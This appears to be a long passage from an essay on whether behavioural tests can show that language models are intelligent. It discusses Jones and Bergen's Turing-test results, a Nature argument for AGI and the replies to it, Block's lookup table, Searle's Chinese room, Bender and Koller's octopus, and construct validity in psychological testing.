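| Independent | 59 | 2 | 27 to 1 |
| A tenth of the systems without the ability share a trick that works on every test | 59 | 90 | about 2 to 3 |
| The same systems pass every test | 90 | 270 | 1 to 3 |

Each test, taken alone, is equally good in all three rows. In the middle row, 90 systems have the trick and fewer than one of the rest passes all five tests by luck, but those 90 are enough to reduce the ratio from 243 to about 6. In the last row, the last four tests add nothing. A developer who reports that a model has passed five tests of reasoning therefore also needs to say whether a system that couldn't reason might have passed them all in the same way.

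The hardest number to estimate is the probability that a system without the ability will pass the test. Researchers would need a collection of systems that they knew lacked the ability and that otherwise resembled the system being tested. In practice, they use whatever simple programs are available.

### Jones and Bergen's Turing test

One such program is ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that matches patterns and gives canned responses. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used it as a baseline in a three-party version of Turing's game. An interrogator chatted by text with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. The participants were 126 students and 158 people from an online research platform, according to *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026). Some models were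 told only that they were in a Turing test. Others were also given the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang.

| Program | Share of games in which interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

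Since each interrogator had to pick one of two players, GPT-4.5's 73 per cent means that the real person won only 27 per cent of the games. A program that nobody could tell from a person would win half. Interrogators were therefore responding to some difference between GPT-4.5 and people, but they misread it. This suggests that the game measures how well a player matches interrogators' expectations of a person, which real people don't always do. Similarly, in the pair's earlier experiment, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), interrogators talked to one player at a time and judged real humans to be human only 67 per cent of the time.

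The persona made a difference of 37 percentage points to the same model. Instructions to be shy and use slang probably didn't make GPT-4.5 so much better at reasoning. They changed its manner, and Dolan reports that interrogators tended to choose players who made small typing errors, didn't know things and avoided sounding formal. But GPT-4.5 was told that it was in a Turing test, and without the persona it didn't work out how to win. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen says that the models can appear human-like but are perhaps less able to figure out what that would take. Planning how to deceive an interrogator arguably takes more intelligence than carrying out the plan, and the researchers did some of that planning.

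The interrogators weren't hopeless, since ELIZA fooled them only 23 per cent of the time. GPT-4.5 with its persona was about three times as likely to win as ELIZA, so if an unknown player is one of those two, a win is reasonable evidence that it is GPT-4.5. But that ratio is not the likelihood ratio for intelligence, because other unintelligent programs may be much better than ELIZA at small talk. GPT-4o, without a persona, did no better than ELIZA. If the game had measured intelligence of any ordinary kind, GPT-4o would have done better, since it could write working computer programs and explain the French Revolution, while ELIZA mostly turned people's sentences back on them.

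Giving the interrogators ten more minutes probably made little difference. Dolan reports a replication with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute conversations, in which GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games, LLaMa 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. The two language models again used a persona. GPT-5's lower figure might reflect the model or the extra time, but LLaMa's was the same as in the shorter games.

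Most interrogators made small talk about daily life, opinions and feelings. Rapaport, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, distinguishes such friendly conversation from "aggressive probing" by an expert looking for a machine's weaknesses. Turing asked only for an average interrogator, so Jones and Bergen were fair to him. But the choice of interrogator affects what a win shows. Bergen concludes that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness", and his results support this.

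### The argument in *Nature*

Anyone who wants to show that a model is intelligent therefore needs more than the Turing test. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) argues that it does. Eddy Keming Chen, a philosopher, wrote it with the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Bergen of the Turing test) and David Danks, who works on philosophy and data science. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their starting definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". A machine that has it is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

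According to Erika Johnson's account for their university, they think a generally intelligent system needs breadth, meaning abilities in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. It needn't be perfect or master every domain, which no individual human could do either, and it needn't work as a human brain does or surpass people.

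Their evidence comes in three tiers:

- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier requires gold-medal performance in olympiads, problem-solving at PhD level in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

The authors say that the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that few people reach the third. Their reasoning can be set out as an inference to the best explanation, the kind of reasoning that picks whichever explanation accounts best for the observations:

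1. People have general intelligence.
2. People recognise it in each other by inferring it from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head.
3. It would be unfair to require more of machines.
4. Language models converse adequately and solve expert problems in many fields.
5. General intelligence explains this better than rival explanations do, such as the "stochastic parrot" theory that models merely recombine patterns from their training data and must fail on truly new problems.
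6. So language models have general intelligence.

The argument first assumes that humans have general intelligence, as the philosopher Kenny Easwaran points out at Daily Nous. The authors acknowledge that some people deny this, and set that view aside. Chen's summary for Johnson is suitably conditional: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

### Does the definition hold still?

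Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, thinks the authors' definition of intelligence shifts. They first define intelligence by the tasks humans can do. When critics object that models have no bodies, the authors answer that a disembodied alien communicating by radio would count as intelligent, and that demanding a body is an anthropocentric bias. Story replies that their own definition was anthropocentric, and that the alien would fail it if moving one's limbs were among the tasks. The authors could answer that moving limbs isn't a cognitive task, or that "almost all" leaves room for a few exceptions. But then they need to say whether packing a suitcase or finding the way out of an unfamiliar building is cognitive before they count how many tasks the models can do.

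Another worry is that the paper seems to define intelligence by behaviour but then treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence. If general intelligence is just the ability to do almost all the tasks, it can't explain why models can do them, just as "it makes people sleepy" can't explain why a pill makes people sleepy. If general intelligence is something further that explains the models' success, the paper doesn't say what it is.

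This is partly right. Nobody has watched a model attempt almost all the tasks that people can do, so concluding that it can do them goes beyond the evidence, even if intelligence is defined by behaviour. A driving examiner also goes beyond what she has seen when she passes a learner after forty minutes. A behavioural definition of intelligence is therefore compatible with treating test results as evidence, but the conclusion can no longer be called an explanation. It is a forecast that models which did well on these tasks would do well on the rest, and its reliability depends on the quality of the sample.

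Johnson's use of "alien" intelligence to describe the authors' view of machines invites a similar worry. The authors argue that a general intelligence needn't be able to do everything, and point out that people can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can. An advocate might then treat a model's odd failures as signs of an alien kind of intelligence rather than as evidence against intelligence. That would be circular if the only reason for calling the failures alien were a prior belief that the model is intelligent, but not if its successes had already provided good evidence of intelligence. Stephen Hawking's physics convinces people that he was intelligent, even though he couldn't tie his shoelaces.

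Even so, excusing a system's failures also weakens the evidence from its successes, as Bayes' rule shows. In the earlier example, a system with the ability passed with probability 0.9. Suppose that an alien intelligence with the ability would pass only half the time, because its strengths and weaknesses are so unlike ours. A failure would then leave the odds that it has the ability at about 1 to 17, instead of 1 to 86. But a pass would leave them at 10 to 9, instead of 2 to 1, because the likelihood ratio falls from 18 to 10. An advocate can't assume a probability of 0.5 when interpreting failures and 0.9 when interpreting successes.

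### Is the evidence good enough?

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that Chen and colleagues have confused performance on tasks with intelligence. They say that "AGI" originally meant robust and flexible competence, including in unfamiliar situations, and that people have since weakened it to mean good scores on benchmarks. They cite Legg and Hutter's formula as an example of the original standard. This fits badly with their later complaint about "behavior-based definitions", because Legg and Hutter's definition is purely behavioural. It differs from a benchmark in the range of situations it covers, so their argument for the older meaning supports testing more behaviour.

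Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue from psychology that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and then did the same with photographs they hadn't seen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say this does not show abstraction or flexible reasoning beyond the trained context. They are right, and a psychologist who wanted to know what else the pigeons understood would give them another task.

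Their main example from AI works the same way. In a comparison of how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources, the models often reached the same verdicts but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back, while the models still gave confident answers. The researchers infer that similar behaviour conceals different processes of judgement. But this difference in confidence is itself a difference in behaviour, and it is how the researchers noticed that the processes differed. The study is a good argument for using more thorough behavioural tests instead of judging by final verdicts alone.

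They conclude from this that behavioural similarity alone gives "no insight" into whether the underlying processes support things like judgement and reliable generalisation. In Bayes' terms, that would mean a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, with systems that can't generalise passing every test as often as systems that can. That might be true of a badly compromised benchmark, but it is far too strong as a claim about behaviour in general, and it would make school examinations pointless.

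Their factual claims about what models can't do are more likely to go out of date. They wrote that models "struggle with long-horizon reasoning". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs for it, and has found that the tasks leading models can complete have grown rapidly longer over several years. Any particular limit on length is therefore unlikely to last, although a model that completes a long task only some of the time still lacks the reliability that the three authors asked for. They also played down models' proofs of open problems in mathematics, arguing that models mostly search and recombine existing techniques, a point they credit to the mathematician Terence Tao. A commenter at Leiter Reports, pointing to a new paper on AI-assisted solutions to a few such problems, likewise thought the solutions owed more to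 known techniques than to new ones.

They also said that models depend heavily on human help. This was true of GPT-4.5, which did well in the Turing test only with a persona that the researchers had written. They cited evidence that only a minority of firms see meaningful returns from AI, but this is weak evidence about intelligence, since firms can also fail to profit from clever employees.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also at Daily Nous, raises an objection that would apply even if models made no mistakes. He accepts that people infer intelligence from behaviour, but says the inference has to use all the available information, including where the behaviour came from. Shoppers can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a tree. If they knew that a lot of people had been working hard to make imitation fruit, a glance would no longer be enough. An examiner thinks less of a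 perfect answer if the candidate had a phone under the desk. Maudlin concludes that drawing different conclusions from the same behaviour in a person and in a computer is not bias.

This is the best reply to Chen and colleagues because it shows what is wrong with their third step. Fairness requires marking the same answers in the same way, but not being equally confident about what lies behind them, since the prior odds and the chance of a false pass may both differ. The fruit example supports only caution, though, because a suspicious shopper can test the apple further without cutting it open, by smelling it, weighing it, or leaving it out for a month to see whether it rots.

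Maudlin goes further. Asked by another commenter whether any output could be good enough to show that a machine was intelligent, he said no and cited the imaginary table of stored answers. As with Turing's game, the table refutes a definition of intelligence by behaviour but leaves open how likely it is that an actual machine works in a similar way. Maudlin adds that language models prove that an unintelligent system with generally good output need not be impossibly large. This argument assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what he and Chen disagree about.

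## Arguments that no behaviour is enough

Tim Maudlin holds, as other philosophers did before him, that no output could show a machine to be intelligent. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber explains this view by comparing intelligence to a cold. A boy who wants to miss school can cough and stay in bed without having a cold, because a cold requires a germ. People who trust behavioural tests think intelligence is more like fluency in Italian. If Pietro has chatted in perfect Italian for an hour, it would be silly to say he is only faking fluency to win a scholarship.

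The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle each described something that would converse perfectly. Block thought his example would still lack intelligence, and Searle thought his would lack understanding. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller later argued that a system couldn't learn meaning from text alone.

### Block's lookup table

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, first gave behaviourists the best definition of intelligence he could find: a disposition to reply sensibly to anything a person might say, including questions that nobody happens to ask. Intelligence here means the ability to think at all, rather than being cleverer than other people. The definition leaves out Turing's interrogator, because interrogators can be gullible, as many of ELIZA's users were, or can mark down an intelligent machine for its odd style. It relies instead on whether replies are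 "sensible", and Block granted for the sake of argument that behaviourists could define that word without mentioning minds.

A woman who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid may be intelligent but have no disposition to answer sensibly. Block therefore changed "disposition" to "capacity", meaning what a system would do if certain conditions inside it held, such as working hands and a wish to answer.

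Hilary Putnam's super-Spartans don't refute this definition, because they show only that a mental state can exist without the usual behaviour. The reverse is also possible with pain, since a good enough actor could show every sign of it and feel nothing. It is hard to see how an unintelligent actor could pretend to be intelligent, on any subject, for as long as anyone liked, but Block set out to describe one.

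Block imagined a large, clever team with a very large grant listing every sequence of sentences that people could type in an hour, which is an enormous but finite number. The team keeps the sequences that read as conversations in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores these conversations. When an interrogator types "Do you keep cats?", it finds all the conversations that open with those words, picks one at random and types its second sentence, perhaps "Not since Albert died." If the interrogator then asks who Albert was, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types its fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

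The argument runs:

1. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says, then anything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. A machine that looks up all its replies in a complete table is logically possible.
3. Such a machine would have the capacity.
4. It would have "the intelligence of a toaster".
5. So intelligence is not that capacity.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. He accepts that intelligent things can work differently from people. If Martians wrote for human journals and made films that people enjoyed, he says, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their psychology differed from that of humans. He claims only that at least one way of producing replies, looking them all up, doesn't count as intelligent.

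### Objections to Block

One possible objection is that the machine can't reply to *whatever* anyone says, since its table covers only an hour of conversation. Block answers that people have limits too. Few could keep up a conversation for ninety years, and nobody could for five hundred. The objector can say that people would go on if it weren't for death, boredom and limited memory. But this separates a person's ability to use language from her memory and motivation, and a behaviourist has promised to define intelligence without referring to such mechanisms.

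Another objection is that every machine owes its intelligence to its programmers, so it would be unfair to hold this against Block's table machine. Block replies that a machine built to learn and solve problems would have its own intelligence, as a child does whatever her parents contributed. But if the table machine makes a pun, one of its programmers thought of that pun. He compares the machine to a man called Jones, who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but only copies each one's moves against the other. The comparison is imperfect, because a tester could expose Jones by giving him a single opponent, while nothing a tester typed during the hour would expose the table machine.

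Block's main complaint is that the table's processing is too elementary, not that it copies. He says in a footnote that a table that came together by cosmic accident, with no clever authors, would be just as unintelligent. He says the table lacks "richness", and admits that he can't say much about what richness is. He thinks he doesn't have to, just as people could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive without having a better one.

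A determined behaviourist can still say that the machine is intelligent. Legg and Hutter come close to this, since they don't care whether a high-scoring agent uses a gigantic table. This position is consistent, but it implies that a machine that only matches sentences against a list could be as intelligent as a person.

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees with Block that the machine is unintelligent, but because of its linguistic behaviour and not its processing. If he is right, the example supports a form of behaviourism. One could support his claim by noting that the programmers finished the table before the conversation began, so the machine can't tell the time or discuss the morning's news. Block replies to a similar objection that a castaway who knew nothing of the last twenty-five years could still be intelligent. But the castaway could read a clock if someone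 showed him one. Block's best defence is a robot version of the machine. If its senses can deliver only a finite number of patterns in a given time, the programmers could store a response to every sequence of patterns, including the sight of a clock. The robot would then behave like a person until its table ran out, and Ben-Yami's claim would have to rest on something subtler than telling the time.

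### How large the table would be

With 26 letters and a space, a typist can produce 27 different texts of one character, 27 × 27 of two characters, and so on. The number of texts of 1,000 characters is

$$27^{1000} \approx 10^{1431}$$

The observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms, by a common estimate. A 1,000-character text is about 170 words and takes less than a minute to say.

Nearly all of these texts are gibberish, so a sensible team would leave them out. Shieber uses an estimate that ordinary English carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of plausible texts. In a rough calculation, Block took an estimate of $10^{30}$ grammatical twenty-word sentences and supposed that $10^{15}$ of them make sense and that an hour's test takes about a hundred sentences. The team can save a great deal of space by storing only one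 reply to each remark, because the number of possibilities then depends only on the interrogator's fifty sentences.

| What the table covers | Approximate number of entries |
|---|---|
| Every text of 1,000 characters | $10^{1431}$ |
| Plausible English texts of 1,000 characters | $10^{301}$ |
| An hour of conversation, on Block's figures | $10^{1500}$ |
| The same hour, with one stored reply to each remark | $10^{750}$ |

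Even the smallest of these numbers would make the table far too large to build. Block replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because behaviourists were offering an account of what intelligence is, and such an account has to fit every coherently describable case, whether or not physics allows it. He adds that physics might allow this one. If matter were infinitely divisible somewhere, a tape the size of a human head could hold the whole table, and creatures the size of electrons might record it.

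Shieber accepts the logical point but argues that the universe could not hold a table for a long conversation. He says physicists have found a limit on how much information a region of space can hold, however finely its matter divides. He generously estimates that the universe could store $10^{200}$ bits. Each extra bit of conversation doubles the number of conversations the table has to cover, so a table of $N$ bits can cover only about $\log_2 N$ bits of conversation. A table of $10^{200}$ bits would cover about 670 bits, or some 140 words. If he had underestimated the universe's capacity by a thousand orders of magnitude, the table would still run out after about 800 words.

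A table as large as the universe would also be slow, because a signal from the far side would take billions of years to arrive. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, accounts for this delay and reduces the longest test the table could pass from about 37 seconds to 27. A more realistic machine, a ball one mile in radius that stores a trillion bits in every cubic centimetre, could only pass a test shorter than six seconds.

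### Small tables and lucky guesses

A smaller machine might store replies to only some conversations and pass if the interrogator happened to choose one of them. Shieber compares the interrogator to someone who throws darts at random at a board to estimate how much of it is red. Suppose an interrogator holds 100 conversations, chosen at random from all possible ones, and at least 75 go well. A system that could manage fewer than half of all possible conversations would have at most about a 1 in 500 chance of doing this well. With 1,000 conversations and the same success rate, that limit falls to about 1 in $10^{27}$. A machine that stored replies to only a small fraction of possible conversations would therefore almost certainly fail.

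Real interrogators, however, don't choose at random from all possible conversations. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, most of them made small talk. Block suggested a hybrid machine with relatively few stored conversations and ELIZA's tricks, designed to do only as well as an ordinary person who is bored, distracted or inclined to ramble. Shieber's limits don't rule this machine out, because it doesn't have to cover every possible conversation. An interrogator's best protection against it is to ask questions that hardly anyone asks.

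Pruss (2024) proposes capping the machine's memory at about ten times a person's, which would exclude the complete table. In 1978, Daniel Dennett suggested a related condition to Block, that sensible replies should count as intelligence only if the system avoids an exponential explosion of search. Block answered that adding such a condition concedes his point, because it concerns what goes on inside the system. He is right if behaviour is meant to define intelligence, but a tester who treats behaviour as evidence can also check the size of the memory.

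Anyone can make that check on a language model. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) of 16 bits each takes up $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits. By Shieber's method, a complete table of that size would cover only about nine words of conversation. So a model that holds a long conversation on an unusual subject isn't reading its replies from a table like Aunt Bertha's.

Block's argument is strong against the criterial reading but barely affects the evidential one, because a machine that couldn't fit in the universe doesn't make false passes more common. Block's hybrid could make them more common, as could other programs that use tricks nobody has thought of yet.

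### Searle's Chinese room

In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), Searle imagined himself in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the rules tell him which symbols to pass back, identifying them only by shape. The rules are so good that his answers are as convincing as a native speaker's. His argument runs:

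1. If running a certain program were enough for understanding Chinese, then anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. Searle runs the program when he follows the rules.
3. Searle doesn't understand Chinese.
4. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese, and neither is giving the answers that it produces.

This conclusion is far broader than Block's. Block's machine uses one especially stupid method, but the rulebook could contain any program, including one that learns and reasons. Block doesn't accept the broader conclusion. He thinks some systems made of little people shuffling symbols would be intelligent, depending on how their states affect one another.

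The best-known objection is the systems reply, which denies the first premise. Searle is only one part of what runs the program, much as a processor is only one part of a computer. The whole system also includes the rulebook, the symbols and any notes he makes, and it might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Similarly, a Chinese speaker understands Chinese even though no single neuron in their brain does.

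Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head, and hold the same conversations outside the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

This works if nothing going on inside a person can understand what the person doesn't, but defenders of the systems reply needn't grant that. Suppose someone asks the memoriser in English what he wants for lunch, and he says a cheese sandwich. Someone else asks in Chinese, and he writes symbols that request dumplings and explain why he has gone off cheese. The two sets of answers express different tastes, and perhaps different memories, so arguably his head contains two minds, one of which understands Chinese. Searle found this absurd. He said that the part of the man that speaks English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the other part only connects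 symbols with more symbols. But he and his critics disagree about precisely whether the right connections could amount to knowing what a word refers to. The systems reply doesn't show that the room understands, only that the man's ignorance leaves the question open.

People's sense that the room is obviously mindless may also depend on where they imagine standing. Block cites the philosopher William Lycan, who imagined shrinking to the size of a molecule inside a person's sensory cortex. From there, it might seem absurd that the bouncing molecules had anything to do with experience. Block thinks this explains away the reaction to some imagined systems full of little people, but less so when one person does all the work, as in Searle's room. Block's own example of the one-person kind was a robot controlled by a tiny Chinese speaker with a manual of your psychology, who works out that you would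 name Heraclitus as your favourite philosopher and makes the robot say so. In 1981 Block argued, with several hedges, that the robot wasn't thinking. According to Shieber, he has since said that this went too far.

Other critics suggested putting the program in a robot with cameras, so that its symbols would be connected to the things they stand for. Searle replied that the cameras' signals would reach the man in the room as more symbols, and he wouldn't know what those meant either.

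Searle stipulates that the Chinese room gives perfect answers, so his argument doesn't imply that a program will ever make a mistake. Someone who only needs good answers could rely on the room. But if Searle is right, good answers are no evidence of understanding unless the tester also knows that the system is doing more than running a program. Searle thought that people do more than run a program because of the biology of their brains.

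### Bender and Koller's octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), aimed their argument at language models. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, the dispute began with a blog post, grew into a long Twitter argument in 2018, and led to the paper.

They use "form" for anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or the movements of a speaker's mouth. Meaning, in their sense, connects form with something outside language, namely what a speaker is trying to get across, which they call communicative intent. Formally, meaning is a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$, a set of pairs $(e, i)$ in which $e$ is an expression and $i$ is an intent that someone can use it to convey. To understand $e$ is to work out $i$. A listener who hears that a photographer asked someone "to do a Napoleon" has to work out that this means posing with a hand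 inside the coat. The argument runs:

1. Meaning is a relation between language and something outside language.
2. A system trained only on form gets information about only one side of that relation.
3. No system can learn a relation from one side alone.
4. So a system trained only on form can't learn meaning.

To illustrate this, they imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and chatting by telegraph. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only send something like "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that about similar messages. A may be satisfied,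 but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, but the octopus has no idea what to say.

Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

Searle imagines a room that converses perfectly, whereas Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Although their argument starts from what meaning is, it therefore includes a prediction about behaviour that experiments could contradict.

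### Replies to Bender and Koller

Some words seem to get most of their meaning from other words. A child who knows what a mother and a parent are can learn "grandmother" from a definition, and someone can understand "prime number" without being shown one. If meaning consists largely of such connections, form contains a good deal of it. Bender and Koller reply that a network of connections between words leaves out the purpose of language, which is to tell other people things. They also cite Stevan Harnad's point that nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone. His point is persuasive about the network as a whole, but it leaves open how many links to the outside world the network needs.

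An example from map-making suggests that the number could be small. Suppose a woman has a list of the distances between every pair of towns in a country, with each town under a code name. She can draw an accurate map, but she won't know which real town is which, where north is, or whether she has drawn a mirror image. If someone then tells her where three of the towns are (not all in a line), she can place the rest. She has an advantage over the octopus because she knows that the numbers are distances. Still, people wrote the text that models learn from, mostly about the world, so the patterns in it reflect how things are arranged there. The second premise is too strong if it means that form carries no information about anything else, but much more plausible if it means that the octopus can never learn from form which object a coconut is.

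Bender and Koller consider the reply that a system could learn from far more text. They answer that people keep finding new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This is true of an octopus that works like Block's machine. But a language model has room for only about nine words' worth of such a table, so its replies to new messages must come from some kind of generalisation. This doesn't show that the model understands the messages, but it does show that a system without understanding needn't rely on memorised replies.

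Bender and Koller also appeal to how children learn. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and in another study babies learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds when a person played with them in Mandarin, but not when they watched a screen. A machine might learn differently from children, though. And television has pictures as well as speech, so if the findings applied to machines, they would imply that pictures aren't enough either. That is more than Bender and Koller need to show.

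### Models trained on more than text

Bender and Koller exempt several kinds of system from their argument. They allow that a model could learn some meaning from sentence pairs that people have labelled to show how the two relate, for instance that the first implies the second. It could also do so from text paired with photographs, or from dialogues with a record of whether each exchange succeeded. They say that in general a system can learn meaning to the extent that its training data represents what speakers intend.

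Developers now train the leading models on much of what Bender and Koller's thought experiments leave out. In one, a model has a lot of English text and many photographs but nothing to connect them, so it can't say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Captioned photographs supply the connection. In another, a model has read all the Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub but has never seen one run, and the tester asks it to carry out a program. A model that runs its own code during training and receives the output gets the missing information about what programs do. Bender and Koller concede that even the GitHub text contains some of this information, in tests that list inputs with the correct outputs. When people rate a model's replies by whether they got what they asked for, the ratings carry some information about intent.

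So the premise that a system has learned only from form is no longer true of these models, though most of their early training is still on text. The extra data is uneven. Captions can teach a model more about dogs than about mortgages, and raters can reward only what they notice. Bender and Koller's account implies that such a model should have learned some meanings well and others badly. The mislabelled possums are consistent with this, but they may have another explanation.

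Captions, ratings and program outputs all reach the model as numbers, so someone might object that they are only more form. Searle made the same reply about the robot's cameras, but Bender and Koller can't use it without withdrawing their exemptions. The objection would also apply to people, whose eyes send the brain only electrical signals. Searle answered that brains have special biological powers, but that is a claim about brains, not training data.

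Today's chatbots give usable advice about bears and sticks, so the bear example no longer illustrates what language models can't do. This doesn't refute Bender and Koller's argument, because the chatbots' developers used more than text and because there is plenty of written advice about bears.

### When passing a test discredits the test

Trott uses Bender and Koller's paper as one of his clearest examples of axiomatic rejection. Set out in steps, the difficulty he raises for that view is this:

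1. Language models can't understand language.
2. A good test of understanding is one that systems without understanding can't pass.
3. A language model has passed this test.
4. So this is not a good test of understanding.

The argument is valid and works for any test. Bender and Koller reason this way themselves. They discuss translation programs trained on separate collections of text in two languages, with nothing to show which sentences correspond. If such programs ever became as accurate as ordinary ones, they write, it would follow, surprisingly, that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. A more open-minded reader could conclude instead that the programs had learned some meaning from form.

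A test can be good for people and bad for models, so it doesn't follow, as Trott suggests it might, that psychologists should stop using the test on people. A fast time over 26 miles shows that a runner is fit, even though someone on a motorbike could do it faster. But anyone who says a particular test is bad for models should be able to explain how a model could pass it without the ability it is meant to measure. Researchers can sometimes do this by finding a pattern in the questions that gives away the answers and showing that a model fails once they remove it. This gives them a reason to distrust the test that doesn't depend on assuming that models can't understand.

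An axiomatic rejecter could accept evidence other than behaviour, but the kind depends on which condition she thinks models fail to meet. If she follows Block, she can find out whether a system could store the lookup table, or look for evidence of how it works internally. If she follows Bender and Koller, she can look at the training data, and Trott credits them with saying what would partly meet their condition. He objects that nobody can tell which mechanism would count as understanding for Searle. Searle's appeal to "the biological powers of the brain" doesn't help much, because he never said how to detect those powers in anything else.

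She may also not be certain of the argument that convinced her. Suppose she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a program understands Chinese, which is odds of 1 to 19. If it passed a test with a likelihood ratio of 18, like the one in the earlier example, the odds would rise to 18 to 19, or nearly even. But she can use that ratio only if she expects programs without understanding to fail most of the time. Searle gives her no reason to expect this, since his room passes every test. On his view, a pass should hardly change her estimate.

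Bender and Koller's argument is about systems trained only on form, so a fair experiment would use a model that had learned from nothing but text, with no captions, ratings or labelled examples, and ask it to improve a device that nobody had written about before. They predict that the model will fail if the test is sensitive enough. Unless they say beforehand what a sensitive test would look like, they could dismiss every success by saying the test wasn't sensitive enough, and their prediction would not rule anything out.

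## What it takes for a test to measure what it claims to measure

Psychologists had the same problem when testing people. Someone who claims that a questionnaire measures anxiety can explain away any awkward result unless they say in advance how anxious people should score and behave. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) sets out what such a claim requires. In their account, construct validity is at issue whenever a test is meant to measure a quality that no single procedure defines.

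In their main example, students' scores on a test called X have a correlation of 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together along a straight line, and 0 would mean that they have no such relation. The correlation is enough for anyone who only wants to predict sweating. But if the test's author says that X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would probably sweat at the news too.

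These explanations predict different results elsewhere. If X measures anxiety, students with high scores should seem tense to the people they live with and think less clearly when they get painful electric shocks. In the example, scores correlate 0.45 with how tense students seem and 0.55 with how much the shocks impair their thinking. Patients with an anxiety diagnosis also score higher than people without one. If X measured ambition, scores should vary with social class and career plans, but they hardly do.

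Cronbach and Meehl called a system of such predictions a nomological network, meaning a set of laws that connect constructs to one another and to what people can observe. (Freiesleben states in a paper's title that AI benchmarks need one too.) A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, so psychologists will know exactly what anxiety is only when they know all the laws that involve it.

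A measure can become more trustworthy than the evidence first used to justify it. People first noticed that a column of mercury rose when things felt hot. Observers agreed with each other more closely when they used the mercury, samples of the same substance melted at nearly the same reading, and eventually a theory of moving molecules explained why. Now, when a thermometer reading conflicts with how hot something feels, people trust the thermometer. Similarly, people first trusted Binet's intelligence test because its results matched schoolteachers' judgements. By 1955, if a boy had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, a psychologist would question his study habits or the teachers' judgement.

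A failed prediction shows that something in the network is wrong, but not which part. If two tests of the same ability disagree, the fault may lie in either test or in the theory of the ability. Cronbach and Meehl allowed researchers some choice in which part to change, but said that nobody could keep defending a test against repeated negative results. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* later proposed separating the evaluation of a theory from the validation of a test.

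People also need to accept roughly the same network before they can agree that a test is valid. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" only for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it doesn't. Arguments about whether language models understand often have this form, because people disagree about what understanding requires.

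### Kinds of validity

Testers have names for the different ways in which a test can be a good or bad match for a construct:

- **Face validity** means that the test looks right. A page of sums looks like a test of arithmetic. A column of mercury doesn't look like a measure of heat, which shows how little face validity matters.
- **Content validity** means that the tasks are a fair sample of everything the construct covers. A spelling test made up entirely of four-letter words lacks it.
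- **Criterion validity** means that scores match an independent outcome the tester cares about. An employer may have no interest in whether applicants can arrange blocks, but a block test may still predict who will do the job well.
- **Convergent validity** means that scores agree with other measures of the same construct.
- **Discriminant validity** means that scores don't agree too closely with measures of different constructs.

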